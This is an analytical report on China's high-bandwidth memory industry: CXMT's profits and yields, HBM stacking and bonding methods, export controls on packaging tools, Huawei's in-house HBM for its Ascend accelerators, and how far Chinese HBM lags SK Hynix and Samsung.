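CXMT made a profit of 54.4 billion yuan on revenue of 118.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *长鑫科技：2026年前三季度净利润1320.4亿元 同比扭亏为盈* (2026). Its profit for the first nine months was 132 billion yuan, more than three times the accumulated deficit. CXMT credited the global DRAM shortage, higher sales volumes and lower unit costs.

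CXMT's revenue growth in the first quarter came mainly from higher prices. It shipped only 11% more memory than in the previous quarter, but its average price rose by about 57%, according to Wang and colleagues. The boom may be levelling off. 郑 (2026) notes in *直击长鑫业绩说明会* that third-quarter profit was only 3% higher than second-quarter profit. A fall in DRAM prices would leave CXMT with less money for HBM but make HBM more attractive compared with DDR5, so the net effect is hard to predict.

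CXMT's ownership structure could also affect export controls. Wang and colleagues report that CXMT owns about 31% of each of two subsidiaries that run its factories, though agreements with other shareholders give it more than 73% of the votes. Both ownership stakes are below the 50% threshold in BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule, so if BIS put the parent company on the Entity List, the rule might not automatically cover either subsidiary, even once it was back in force.

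Alibaba is a useful shareholder for CXMT's HBM project because it has more reason than an ordinary customer to put up with a weak first product. It owns nearly 4% of CXMT and buys its memory for data centres, and its T-Head unit is one of the two reported testers of CXMT's HBM3E.

### Hiring and the South Korean prosecutions

Many of CXMT's engineers returned to China from foreign companies, according to Wang and colleagues. CXMT has also recruited heavily in Taiwan and South Korea, and dozens of Korean engineers have reportedly worked for the company.

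Some of this hiring has led to criminal cases, such as the South Korean charges against former Samsung employees. Hiring a competitor's engineers is legal, but they can't lawfully bring its confidential process data with them. This rule is hard to enforce because experienced engineers remember much about which settings worked and which failed. Such knowledge is also the most helpful for improving yield, where CXMT's HBM is weakest.

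The charges don't show how much of CXMT's process came from Samsung. Convictions in South Korea would not take away the knowledge or equipment CXMT already has, but they could discourage other engineers from moving. They might also give Samsung material for lawsuits in countries where CXMT wants to sell its chips, a risk that will grow if CXMT wins large foreign customers. Zhao was asked in September about reports that Apple was testing CXMT's memory, and he said the company was open to working with good customers worldwide.

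## Stacking and packaging HBM in China

After making DRAM dies for HBM, a manufacturer has to thin, stack and test them. China is better equipped for this work than for making the dies, because it has large packaging companies and can still buy most of the tools from Japan and Europe. CXMT may lose about three in ten of the stacks it starts, but it probably loses more memory to bad dies.

### From wafer to tested stack

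Hsu (2025) sets out the usual order of work in slides for the research firm TrendForce, using information from SK Hynix. The manufacturer:

1. etches the holes for the through-silicon vias (TSVs) and fills them with copper
2. adds the upper layers of wiring and puts solder bumps on the front
3. glues the wafer to a rigid carrier and grinds down the back to expose the TSVs
4. adds bumps to the back and removes the carrier
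5. cuts the wafer into dies and stacks them on a base die
6. encases the stack in a protective moulding compound.

It tests the dies while they are still on the wafer to reject the bad ones, then tests the finished stack.

TSVs are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 deep, according to ChinaTalk. The wafer has to be thinner than that for them to pass through it, so grinding removes more than 90% of the silicon and leaves about 50 micrometres. Thin dies also keep the stack short enough to fit beside a processor. The current height limit is 775 micrometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*. That allows about 60 micrometres per layer, including the gaps, for a base die and 12 DRAM dies, or about 46 with 16 DRAM dies. Silicon this thin bends easily, which causes much of the difficulty in stacking.

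### Three ways to join the dies

Samsung and Micron use thermocompression bonding with a non-conductive film (TC-NCF). A machine presses dies onto the stack one at a time, heating each until the solder melts and the film between the dies softens and fills the gap. The pressure keeps thin dies flat, but the process is slow. Hsu's slides also show temperatures above 300°C and high stress on the dies.

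SK Hynix has used mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF) since 2019. It places all the dies, then heats the whole stack to melt all the solder at once. A liquid moulding compound then fills the gaps and encases the stack. This takes less heat and time than bonding each layer separately, and the compound carries heat away better than the film does. Moon, Kim and colleagues at SK Hynix built 8-high stacks this way and found that the hottest memory chip ran 14°C cooler than in a TC-NCF stack doing the same work. They were testing their own company's method, but the difference is large. A die that would reach 95°C with film would stay at 81°C, below the 85°C at which DRAM needs extra refreshing.

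The weakness of MR-MUF is that dies can warp, because no machine presses them flat while the solder melts. SK Hynix had trouble with this when it moved to 12 layers, and developed an improved version that can stack dies 40% thinner than before. ChinaTalk says the improved version adds a temporary bonding step.

CXMT has reportedly chosen the SK Hynix method for HBM3 (DIGITIMES, *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap*). It will have to solve the same warping problem and find a suitable moulding compound. SK Hynix developed its compound over several years with Namics, a Japanese materials company, and has an exclusive deal for it, which may hinder CXMT more at this step than export controls do. Some Chinese sources name a domestic company, Huahai Chengke, as CXMT's supplier, but ChinaTalk could not confirm this and expects the two companies to need years of joint work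 to reach a high yield.

Hybrid bonding joins copper pads without solder, so it leaves almost no gap between dies. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces nearly flat, presses them together and heats them until the copper fuses. The memory industry expected to adopt it with HBM5, but Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reports that cost and process control could delay that. Dishing happens when polishing hollows out the soft copper pads, so some don't meet.

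SK Hynix plans to keep using MR-MUF for the HBM4 in Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. CXMT therefore doesn't need hybrid bonding to catch up with the best HBM now on sale, although Huawei wants the technique for its own chips.

### How losses compound

A stack works only if every layer does. If the dies are good and each bond succeeds or fails independently:

stack yield = (yield of one bonding step)^(number of layers)

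| Yield of one bonding step | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

Bad dies that pass the first test add to these losses. If 98% of the dies in the stack are good and 98% of the bonds work, each layer has a 96% chance of working, so only 72% of 8-high stacks will work.

The formula suits thermocompression best, because the machine joins one layer at a time. In MR-MUF, one bad reflow can break several joints in the same stack, so the same number of bad joints ruins fewer stacks than the formula predicts.

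Wang and colleagues estimated that 70% of CXMT's 8-high HBM3 stacks survive assembly, which implies a yield of about 95.6% per layer. At the same rate, 59% of 12-high stacks would survive, so CXMT would need to improve its bonding to keep its stack yield from falling as it adds layers.

These figures also show why manufacturers test dies before stacking them. Some hybrid bonding joins two whole wafers, which is fast but doesn't let manufacturers leave out bad dies. If 80% of the dies on each wafer worked, 64% of two-layer stacks would have no bad dies, but only 17% of eight-layer stacks would. At the 35% die yield that Wang and colleagues estimate for CXMT's HBM3, about 0.02% of eight-layer stacks would have no bad dies. Repair circuits could save some stacks, but not nearly enough. YMTC, the NAND maker, has useful experience of hybrid bonding, but its flash chips don't require stacking eight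 or twelve DRAM dies.

### The companies that stack HBM in China

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron each make and stack their own DRAM dies. In China, several companies are dividing the work or competing for it. None of them had HBM in volume production by late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026).

CXMT wants to do at least part of the stacking itself. Its parent company, Innotron, was to build a packaging plant in Shanghai with a capacity of 30,000 "units" a month and start production by mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker gets $2.4 billion to build HBM for AI processors*, which cited Bloomberg. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* reported that CXMT also planned to add HBM3 production lines to its Shanghai factory.

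The report doesn't define a unit, but a wafer seems much more likely than a stack. If a unit is a stack, the plant could handle the output of fewer than 2,000 HBM wafers a month, at the earlier estimate of 18 working stacks per wafer. Its monthly output would be enough for only 3,750 Ascend 910Cs, which would be very little for $2.4 billion. If a unit is a wafer, the plant could handle all 30,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be able to use for HBM at the end of 2026.

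XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker also known as Wuhan Xinxin, is developing HBM too. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei. If CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month, XMC's output would be equivalent to about 3,000. The one-tenth ratio is a modelling assumption, so it is weak evidence of how much capacity XMC has installed.

Tongfu Microelectronics is the world's third-largest contract packaging and testing company, and AMD is one of its main customers and shareholders. It has sent HBM samples to selected customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Third Chinese company begins HBM memory production for AI processors*. Tongfu doesn't make DRAM, so it must get the dies from another company.

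JCET, another large packaging company, showed an HBM3E package design at the Semicon China trade fair in 2026. Wccftech reports a bandwidth of 960 GB/s per stack, or 7.5 Gb/s per pin on a 1,024-bit interface. That is faster than standard HBM3 but slower than SK Hynix's HBM3E. JCET had no way to manufacture the design, so it is weak evidence of what China can produce.

YMTC may join as well. It has been developing DRAM and plans to use half of a new plant to make it, but Tom's Hardware expects the company to concentrate on assembling HBM with local partners. Notebookcheck mentions a possible partnership with CXMT.

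Patel and colleagues think this division of work will speed up China's progress, because several companies are developing the same skills and competing for orders. CXMT can also expand without building every packaging line itself. Tom's Hardware calls outsourcing "virtually unavoidable" for memory makers that want to increase HBM output.

Dividing the work between a DRAM maker and a packaging company also has disadvantages. When a stack fails, the two companies have to work out which of them caused the fault, and each may be reluctant to share its data. SK Hynix, by contrast, can change the die, the bonding process and the test together.

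The order of the manufacturing steps also limits how much CXMT can outsource. Patel and colleagues write that JCET and Tongfu are building capacity for TSVs as well as stacking. But in the process Hsu describes, the manufacturer makes the TSVs before it adds the upper wiring. To outsource the TSVs, CXMT would have to send out half-finished wafers and take them back, or use a different process that makes the TSVs later. It will probably keep TSV etching and filling in its own factories and outsource some of the thinning and stacking.

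### Which tools China can still buy

Epoch AI has published a table showing which stacking tools are under export controls, and concludes that the controls don't cover most of the steps that create a stack. It compiled the table to assess Huawei's plans for stacking logic dies, so the table includes hybrid bonders but omits solder bonding, moulding and memory testing, which CXMT needs for HBM.

The table below adds some of the missing steps and compares Epoch AI's findings with the equipment entries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in December 2024. The third column shows whether a tool needs a licence for China based on its technical description alone.

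| Step | Foreign suppliers | Licence needed because of the tool's description? | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSV etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes, above three thresholds | AMEC, Naura |
| TSV filling | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Apparently not for ordinary copper plating | ACM Research |
| Grinding | DISCO, Accretech | No | Hwatsing, for the related polishing step |
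| Etching to expose the TSVs | Not in Epoch AI's table | Yes, with four listed features | Unclear |
| Temporary bonding | EV Group, SUSS MicroTec | No | Unclear |
| Dicing | DISCO, Panasonic | No | Unclear |
| Solder bonding | Hanmi | No | Naura, Maxwell and U-Precision are developing assembly tools |
| Hybrid bonding | Besi, EV Group, Applied Materials | No | Naura |
| Memory testing | Not in Epoch AI's table | No | Unclear |

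As Epoch AI says, the list does not restrict exports of bonding tools to China. BIS puts several kinds of bonder, along with equipment for working on the backs of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres, in an entry with only anti-terrorism controls, which don't require a licence for China.

The entry for TSV etching covers a tool only if it meets all three thresholds: it etches silicon faster than 7 micrometres a minute, varies in depth by no more than 2% across the wafer, and can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. At 7 micrometres a minute, a hole 50 micrometres deep takes about seven minutes. A tool that etches at 6 would fall outside the entry and take a little over eight minutes, so a chipmaker could make up the lost output by buying about 17% more machines.

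Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT could still get leading through-silicon via (TSV) equipment from Japanese suppliers. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC advertises an etcher that makes holes as narrow as 1 micrometre and several hundred deep, which is more than HBM requires. Chinese toolmakers may exaggerate, and a good specification doesn't guarantee good throughput, but according to ChinaTalk, China is probably already self-sufficient in this step.

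Epoch AI marks TSV filling as controlled, but the text of the December 2024 rule doesn't clearly support this. The rule lists equipment for plating cobalt and for making copper wiring with a cobalt or ruthenium layer, but not equipment for ordinary copper plating of TSVs. In any case, China has an alternative in ACM Research, which has most of its operations in Shanghai and sells a copper plating machine for deep TSVs (Silicon Semiconductor, *ACM Research Enters 3D TSV Copper Plating Market*).

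More importantly, the table omits the separate control on American supplies to plants that make advanced DRAM, which applies even to ordinary dicing saws. The label "not controlled" therefore understates the restrictions on American tools going to CXMT's main factories, though it is more accurate for Japanese and Dutch tools.

The location of the stacking line could also matter, because a separate plant that only thins and stacks finished wafers might not count as making advanced DRAM. American companies might then be able to supply it more freely. This is roughly why Patel and colleagues want controls to cover the packaging companies as well as CXMT.

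Sources disagree about whether export controls restrict solder bonders. ChinaTalk writes that the controls don't cover the bonding equipment used for HBM, while Patel and colleagues describe advanced thermocompression bonders from Hanmi, a South Korean toolmaker, as restricted. Both could be right if ChinaTalk means the control list and Patel and colleagues mean sales to particular factories. The disagreement matters little in practice, because Patel and colleagues think CXMT can use older, slower machines without adding much to its costs.

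China has been buying more from companies that sell hybrid bonding equipment. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of machines that bond individual dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. This is only weak evidence of investment in HBM, because Besi also sells other packaging machines and Chinese customers could use its hybrid bonders for logic chips.

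Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Naura, Maxwell and U-Precision were developing tools specifically for assembling HBM, and that if they succeed, China could make HBM entirely with domestic tools in several years. Until then, a ban on Japanese and European bonding tools would probably slow China's expansion considerably. BIS has made little use of this option.

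### Whether dies or stacking limit output more

A CXMT wafer has about 584 HBM3 dies. At the 35% yield estimated earlier, about 380 of them fail before stacking, and CXMT can start about 25 stacks with the other 204. If 30% of those stacks fail, CXMT loses another 61 good dies.

Perfect stacking would therefore raise CXMT's output by 43%, while raising its die yield to the 67% implied by its DDR5 defect rate would raise output by 91%. On these figures, die yield is a larger problem than stacking.

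This conclusion depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues divide the losses, and little independent evidence exists to check it. In September, DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı* also put CXMT's final yield for 8-high HBM3 at 25%, but it may be repeating Wang and colleagues' estimate. Reuters reported a similar yield of 20% to 30% for HBM3E, but *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) describes this as the share of usable "chips", which could mean dies or finished stacks. If it means dies, and 70% of stacks survive, CXMT's overall yield would be 14% to 21%.

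CXMT's decision to redesign its HBM3E for better yield is consistent with a problem in the dies, although a new design could also make them easier to stack.

A shortage of stacking equipment could limit output regardless of yields. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Tom's Hardware has argued that slow bonding, warping and poor assembly yields could restrict supply even if the DRAM dies are good. If the Shanghai plant opened on time and its capacity is 30,000 wafers a month, equipment is probably no longer the main limit. If the plant is late, CXMT could have more good dies than it can stack.

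Yields for 8-high and 12-high stacks made from the same dies would help show how much of the loss comes from the dies and how much from stacking. Extra layers increase stacking losses but don't change the die yield, so the drop from 8 to 12 layers shows how much each bonding step loses. For example, if the overall yield fell from 25% to 20%, the implied yield would be about 39% for the dies and 95% for each bonding step. If it fell only to 24%, the implied yields would be about 27% and 99%, so nearly all the loss would come from the dies.

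CXMT is unlikely to publish these figures, but its purchases and inventory could provide clues. A growing stock of tested HBM dies would point to a shortage of stacking capacity, while idle bonding machines would point to a shortage of good dies. Large orders for moulding compound would suggest that CXMT expects to have enough dies to stack.

Stacking will probably become the larger problem if CXMT improves its die yield. With a die yield of 70% and no improvement in bonding, CXMT would lose 30% of its dies before assembly and then 41% of its 12-high stacks.

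## Huawei's own HBM for its Ascend accelerators

In September 2025, Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, announced two kinds of Huawei HBM in a keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). This was almost a year before CXMT was reportedly making even small quantities of HBM3E. The cheaper kind, HiBL 1.0, has been on sale in an accelerator card since March 2026 and is probably closer to phone memory than to HBM. The faster kind, HiZQ 2.0, is almost certainly real HBM, and Huawei has not said who makes it.

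### The roadmap and what has shipped

Xu gave the release dates and the figures for HiZQ. The 950PR's figures come from 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026), the 960's from Faisal's *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (2026), and the 970's bandwidth from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Release date in the 2025 roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
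| Ascend 950PR | HiBL 1.0 | 128 | 1.6 | First quarter of 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | HiZQ 2.0 | 144 | 4.0 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Ascend 960 | Not named | 288 | 9.6 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | Not named | Not public | 14.4 | Fourth quarter of 2028 |

The later figures are targets, and some have already changed. Xu promised that the 960 would have twice the 950's memory bandwidth, or 8 TB/s rather than 9.6. In September 2026 Huawei also brought one version, the 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). The 960's memory capacity has stayed the same. Xu described a system of 15,488 Ascend 960s with 4,460 terabytes of memory, or 288 GB each.

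DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance* reported that Huawei released the 950PR on schedule, together with a card called the Atlas 350. But the card has only 112 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, according to TrendForce. Both are exactly seven-eighths of the chip's full specification, which suggests that the memory has eight equal parts, or a multiple of eight, and that Huawei switched off an eighth of them. Chipmakers often do this so they can sell packages with a defect. The card's peak computing speed is also 22% below the figure Xu gave, so Huawei may have had yield problems with the logic dies too, or may have wanted to save power.

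There is less evidence about the 950DT. On November 25, Eastmoney (东方财富网) wrote that the 950 series already carried Huawei's own HBM and listed both versions, but it gave no delivery figures. The chip may be shipping in small numbers.

### Why Huawei uses two memories

The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same logic dies and differ mainly in memory. Xu presented the 950PR as a chip for recommendation systems and for prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic. The 950DT is for training and for decode, which needs memory bandwidth.

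A company with both chips can divide each request between them. A 950PR reads the prompt, builds the key-value cache and sends it to a 950DT, which generates the answer. The transfer should take little time. Xu put the chips' bandwidth to other chips at 2 TB/s, which Epoch AI takes to be the total for both directions. At 1 TB/s one way, a 1 GB cache would take about a millisecond to send, compared with roughly 280 milliseconds to read a 2,000-token prompt in the earlier example. Transfers between distant chips in a large system would be slower.

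Xu attributed the split to cost, saying customers shouldn't have to pay for fast memory that prefill barely uses. Epoch AI attributes it to scarcity, because Huawei could get plenty of cheaper memory but little HBM. Both explanations are probably true. Nvidia can buy HBM more easily than Huawei, yet its RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell card uses graphics memory and has the same bandwidth and 4-bit computing speed as the 950PR.

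The disadvantage is that customers need the right mix of the two chips. A company with too many 950PRs can use the spares for decode, but each would generate text at less than half the speed of a 950DT.

### Whether HiBL is really HBM

Xu called HiBL a "low-cost HBM" that was more cost-effective than HBM3E. Epoch AI thinks it is more likely to resemble LPDDR, the memory in phones, for three reasons:

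- A picture that appears to show the 950PR has large memory modules above and below the logic dies, too far away for HBM.
- The chip has the same capacity as the older Ascend 910C but half the bandwidth.
- Huawei began mass production in early 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but a lot of LPDDR.

If the picture is genuine, it is the best evidence, because HBM's thousands of wires work only over very short distances. Epoch AI calls the picture "purported", though it later states as fact that the memory is LPDDR. The timing is weaker evidence, since Huawei also had foreign HBM in stock.

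Accounting for capacity strengthens the bandwidth argument, because HiBL delivers much less bandwidth per gigabyte than HBM. The figure for LPDDR5X, the fastest phone memory CXMT made in volume at the time, assumes a 16-gigabit die with 16 data pins at 9.6 Gb/s each.

| Memory | Bandwidth per GB of capacity (GB/s) |
|---|---|
| LPDDR5X | 9.6 |
| HiBL 1.0 | 12.5 |
| HiZQ 2.0, 144 GB version | 27.8 |
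| HBM2E, 16 GB stack | 28.8 |
| HBM3E, 36 GB stack | 32.7 |

Huawei could have matched HiBL's figures with eight 16 GB stacks of HBM running at about 1.6 Gb/s per pin, slower than Samsung's HBM2 in 2016. Running scarce stacks that slowly would make little sense when the same number could go into a 910C with twice the bandwidth.

HiBL doesn't quite fit ordinary LPDDR5X either. Sixty-four such dies would hold 128 GB but deliver only about 1.2 TB/s. Epoch AI also suggests that CXMT might have designed a custom memory for Huawei, somewhere between LPDDR and HBM. This explanation fits the numbers best, and with one customer and one supplier, the companies would have little need to follow an industry standard.

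Both versions use the same logic die, which is some evidence for Huawei's description. LPDDR and HBM need different interface circuits, so supporting both would require Huawei to include both sets on the die or put one on a separate die. A custom memory with an HBM-like interface would avoid this.

A teardown could settle the matter, as one did for the origin of the 910C's parts, but nobody appears to have published one for the 950. Under the US export rule, HiBL would count as HBM only if its modules together covered less than 800 square millimetres, because 1,600 GB/s over a larger area is below the threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimetre.

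### What HiZQ has to be

The evidence that HiZQ is HBM is much stronger. The 144 GB version of the 950DT needs 36 GB and about 1,000 GB/s from each of its four stacks. With the usual 1,024 data pins per stack, each pin would have to run at 7.8 Gb/s, faster than standard HBM3 but slower than HBM3E.

Huawei's announced bandwidth is a demanding target for a Chinese supplier. CXMT's HBM3E performs more like SK Hynix's HBM3, according to the sources Reuters cited in October. If that means 819 GB/s per stack, four stacks would deliver 3.3 TB/s, about 18% less than Huawei announced. CXMT would have to improve the memory, or Huawei would have to accept a slower chip or use a wider interface.

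Capacity is also a problem, because a 36 GB stack normally has twelve 24-gigabit dies and CXMT reportedly planned its first 12-high stacks for 2027. The 96 GB version has the same bandwidth and would need only eight such dies per stack. Epoch AI assumes that all 950DTs made in 2026 are this version.

### Who makes Huawei's memory

Huawei doesn't necessarily manufacture the memories it calls proprietary. Nvidia also has its own HBM technology, NVHBM, which memory companies will supply. Huawei could likewise design the interface and the base die and buy the DRAM from another company. In late November 2026, Downing wrote, without citing a named source, that Huawei was shipping its own HBM.

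CXMT is the most likely supplier of HiBL, since by early 2026 it was making enough LPDDR for hundreds of thousands of accelerators. The evidence that it supplies HiZQ is weaker. CXMT reportedly sent Huawei HBM3 samples in 2025, as Zuhair wrote in *China's CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei*, but by the following spring CXMT had placed no orders for mass production, according to Wccftech. Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon are reportedly testing CXMT's HBM3E. Huawei could be testing it too, although no report says so, since it has more reason than either company to keep its suppliers secret.

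There is even less evidence about other Chinese companies. Epoch AI assumes in its model that XMC supplies Huawei, rather than reporting actual deliveries. It mentions SwaySure, a Shenzhen memory company with reported links to Huawei, and Fujian Jinhua only as companies likely to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. Jinhua's recent chips use a 25-nanometre process, so it would have to improve its technology considerably to get there.

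Some of the memory could also be foreign. The 960's specifications fit the report, summarised by Stan, that the 960DT will run largely on Korean memory. Eight 36 GB stacks would provide exactly the 960's 288 GB, and each would need to deliver 1,200 GB/s to reach its total of 9.6 TB/s, almost the same as SK Hynix's HBM3E. Huawei has not published the number of stacks, so the match could be a coincidence.

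The same could be true of some 950DTs. Huawei's stockpile was mostly HBM2E, which is too slow and too small for the chip, so any Korean memory in it would probably have to be smuggled HBM3 or HBM3E. That would give Huawei a reason not to name the source. But a Chinese supplier would also want secrecy. CXMT is not on the Entity List, and open sales of HBM to Huawei would strengthen the argument for adding it.

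### The design for ISSCC 2027

Huawei is also working on a more ambitious memory. On November 23, 2026, IEEE published the draft programme of the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a leading chip-design conference. IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026) lists the four Huawei papers in the programme. The title of one describes a custom HBM with memory controllers, 64 channels and 4,096 data pins, built from five wafers joined by hybrid bonding. A team from Shenzhen will present the paper on February 16, 2027.

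The design has twice as many data pins and twice as many channels (groups of pins that work independently) as the HBM4 standard, so each channel has 64 pins in both. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes this as twice the pin density, but the title gives only the number of pins. The density would be double only if the stack were no larger than an HBM4 stack.

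Memory can make up for slower pins by having more of them. The table shows how fast Huawei's pins would have to run to match the bandwidth of other memories. The last row is a product with 17 Gb/s pins that Samsung will present at the same conference, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026).

| Memory to match | Data pins | Speed per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Speed needed with 4,096 pins (Gb/s) |
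|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.2 | 1,178 | 2.3 |
| HBM4 standard | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 4.0 |
| Samsung's HBM4 | 2,048 | 11.7 | 2,995 | 5.9 |
| Samsung's HBM4E | 2,048 | 17.0 | 4,352 | 8.5 |

The stack's pins would run at 3.6 Gb/s, no faster than those of HBM2E, but it would still deliver about 1,840 GB/s, nearly as much as standard HBM4. Slower pins are easier to design and tolerate noisier signals. This suits China, whose chipmakers lack the advanced processes that Samsung uses for the base die of its HBM4.

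A wider interface makes signals harder to synchronize. Signals from different layers of a stack arrive at slightly different times, and SemiAnalysis' *ISSCC 2026 NVIDIA and Broadcom CPO* explains that the mismatch gets worse with more channels and taller stacks. Samsung had to add circuits to its HBM4 to measure and correct the delay in each of 32 channels. Huawei's memory has 64 channels to align, but only five layers.

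The DRAM also has to supply all this data. If one of the five layers is a base die, the other four would each have to feed 1,024 data lines, as many as a whole stack of HBM3E has. With 24-gigabit dies, those four layers would hold only 12 GB, a quarter as much as Samsung's HBM4E. Huawei could use larger dies, but each would be more likely to have a defect.

Memory controllers, which schedule reads and writes, normally take up area on the processor. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia plans to move some of this logic into the memory stack and says this will leave 25% more area for computing. Extra area would be especially useful to Huawei, because SMIC fits only about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC.

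Faisal writes that Huawei has put the controllers in the stack, but 李 (2026) notes in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* that the programme doesn't disclose their layout. If the controllers are in the stack, the 4,096 data lines might run only between them and the DRAM, with a narrower and faster link to the processor. The comparison with HBM4's 2,048 external pins would then be misleading.

### What wafer-level bonding costs in yield

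Hybrid bonding allows much denser connections than solder, which helps with such a wide interface. Bonding whole wafers and cutting them into stacks afterwards also avoids placing thousands of thin dies one by one. But this method traps bad dies in the stacks, and it requires dies of the same size in every layer, so a small controller die would waste silicon.

The next table compares the two approaches for five-layer stacks, assuming that 98% of bonds work, every layer has the same die yield, and testing finds every bad die. Each figure is the number of working stacks as a share of the number that perfect wafers and bonding would give.

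| Die yield | Bonding whole wafers | Stacking tested dies |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% | 88% |
| 90% | 54% | 83% |
| 80% | 30% | 74% |
| 35% | 0.5% | 32% |

At a 95% yield, the loss might be acceptable in return for the denser connections. At 80%, the yield CXMT has reportedly reached for DDR5, Huawei would get less than half as many stacks from the same wafers as it would by stacking tested dies. Real results could be better, because memory dies have spare cells for repairs, and Huawei could turn off a faulty channel and sell the stack with less capacity. They could also be worse, because alignment and defects become harder to control with each layer, as 王 (2026) points out in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*. This is probably part of the reason for the small number of layers.

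ISSCC accepts only designs with measurements from real silicon, so Huawei very likely has working chips. A few good samples would be enough for acceptance, even if most of the stacks failed. The programme doesn't list the memory's speed, capacity, power use, yield or DRAM manufacturer. CXMT will present its own wafer-bonding work at the conference, and YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for flash memory, so Huawei has more than one possible partner.

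王 writes that it is unclear whether the design is connected to the memories Huawei has planned for its Ascend chips. Huawei has not announced a product that uses the design. The 960DT is due around the time of the conference and will reportedly depend on Korean memory. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is therefore probably the earliest accelerator that could use the design in large numbers.

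## How far behind Chinese HBM is in late 2026

CXMT began volume production of HBM3E in November 2026, according to a Morgan Stanley report summarised in 林 (2026), *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*. That was about two and three-quarter years after SK Hynix did. But CXMT's version reportedly performs more like HBM3, which SK Hynix had by then been making for almost four and a half years. Published estimates of the gap range from two to five years, largely because they compare different events or products. Nearly all concern CXMT, since Huawei has published no yields or volumes for its own memory.

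### What the published estimates measure

The two-year figure dates from September 2025, when Chen relayed the SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT might mass-produce HBM3E in 2026. A month later, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* put the gap at three to four years, because DIGITIMES expected CXMT to finish developing HBM3E only in 2027. Both estimates seem to be measured from SK Hynix's HBM3E in 2024, so they differ mostly on CXMT's schedule.

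Later estimates vary just as much. The Investor reported in August 2026 that people familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind, but didn't specify what they were comparing. In December, 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026) returned to an estimate of about two years and added that CXMT was also behind in yield and technology.

Estimates in generations have the same problem. Reuters put CXMT at least one generation behind in commercial production, because Samsung was already selling HBM4. Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind. The gap in samples is also two generations, if HBM4E counts as its own generation. According to 许's *三星HBM4E良率突破70%，第七代AI内存开发进入稳定阶段*, Samsung sent customers 12-high HBM4E samples in May 2026. CXMT's customers were testing HBM3E at the time.

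The table compares the three companies on each measure. Figures without a listed source come from company announcements and press reports covered earlier.

| Measure | CXMT | SK Hynix | Samsung | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest samples with customers | HBM3E, by August 2026 | HBM4E, June 2026 | HBM4E, May 2026 | The Investor |
| First volume production of HBM3E | November 2026 | Early 2024 | By late 2024 | 林 for CXMT |
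| Newest HBM in volume production | HBM3E | HBM4 | HBM4, since February 2026 | The Investor, 许 |
| Customer qualification | None announced for HBM3E | Nvidia's main supplier by 2024 | Told in January 2025 to redesign its HBM for Nvidia | The Investor for CXMT |
| Newest DRAM process | G5, roughly 1a, in production | Behind Samsung on 1d, according to Samsung | 1d, due for production approval in November 2026 | Wang and colleagues, 许 |
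| Stack height | 8-high, with 12-high planned for 2027 | 12-high | 12-high | The Investor for the Korean makers |
| HBM3E yield | 20% to 40%, depending on the source | About 70% | About 70% | Reuters, 林 |
| Total DRAM capacity, end of 2026 (wafers a month) | 350,000 | 595,000 | 720,000 | Wang and colleagues |
| Share of HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Close to zero | 50% | 33% | Reuters |

CXMT is closest to the Korean companies in total DRAM capacity and furthest behind in HBM sales. The process row needs some caution because it compares a CXMT process in production with one that Samsung was still preparing. CXMT also hasn't said which process it uses for HBM3E, and its HBM3 samples used the older G4.

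### The lag between like events

A lag in years means most when it compares the same step for the same kind of product.

| Event | Leader's date | CXMT's date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 in production | Samsung, January 2016 | 2024 | About 8 years |
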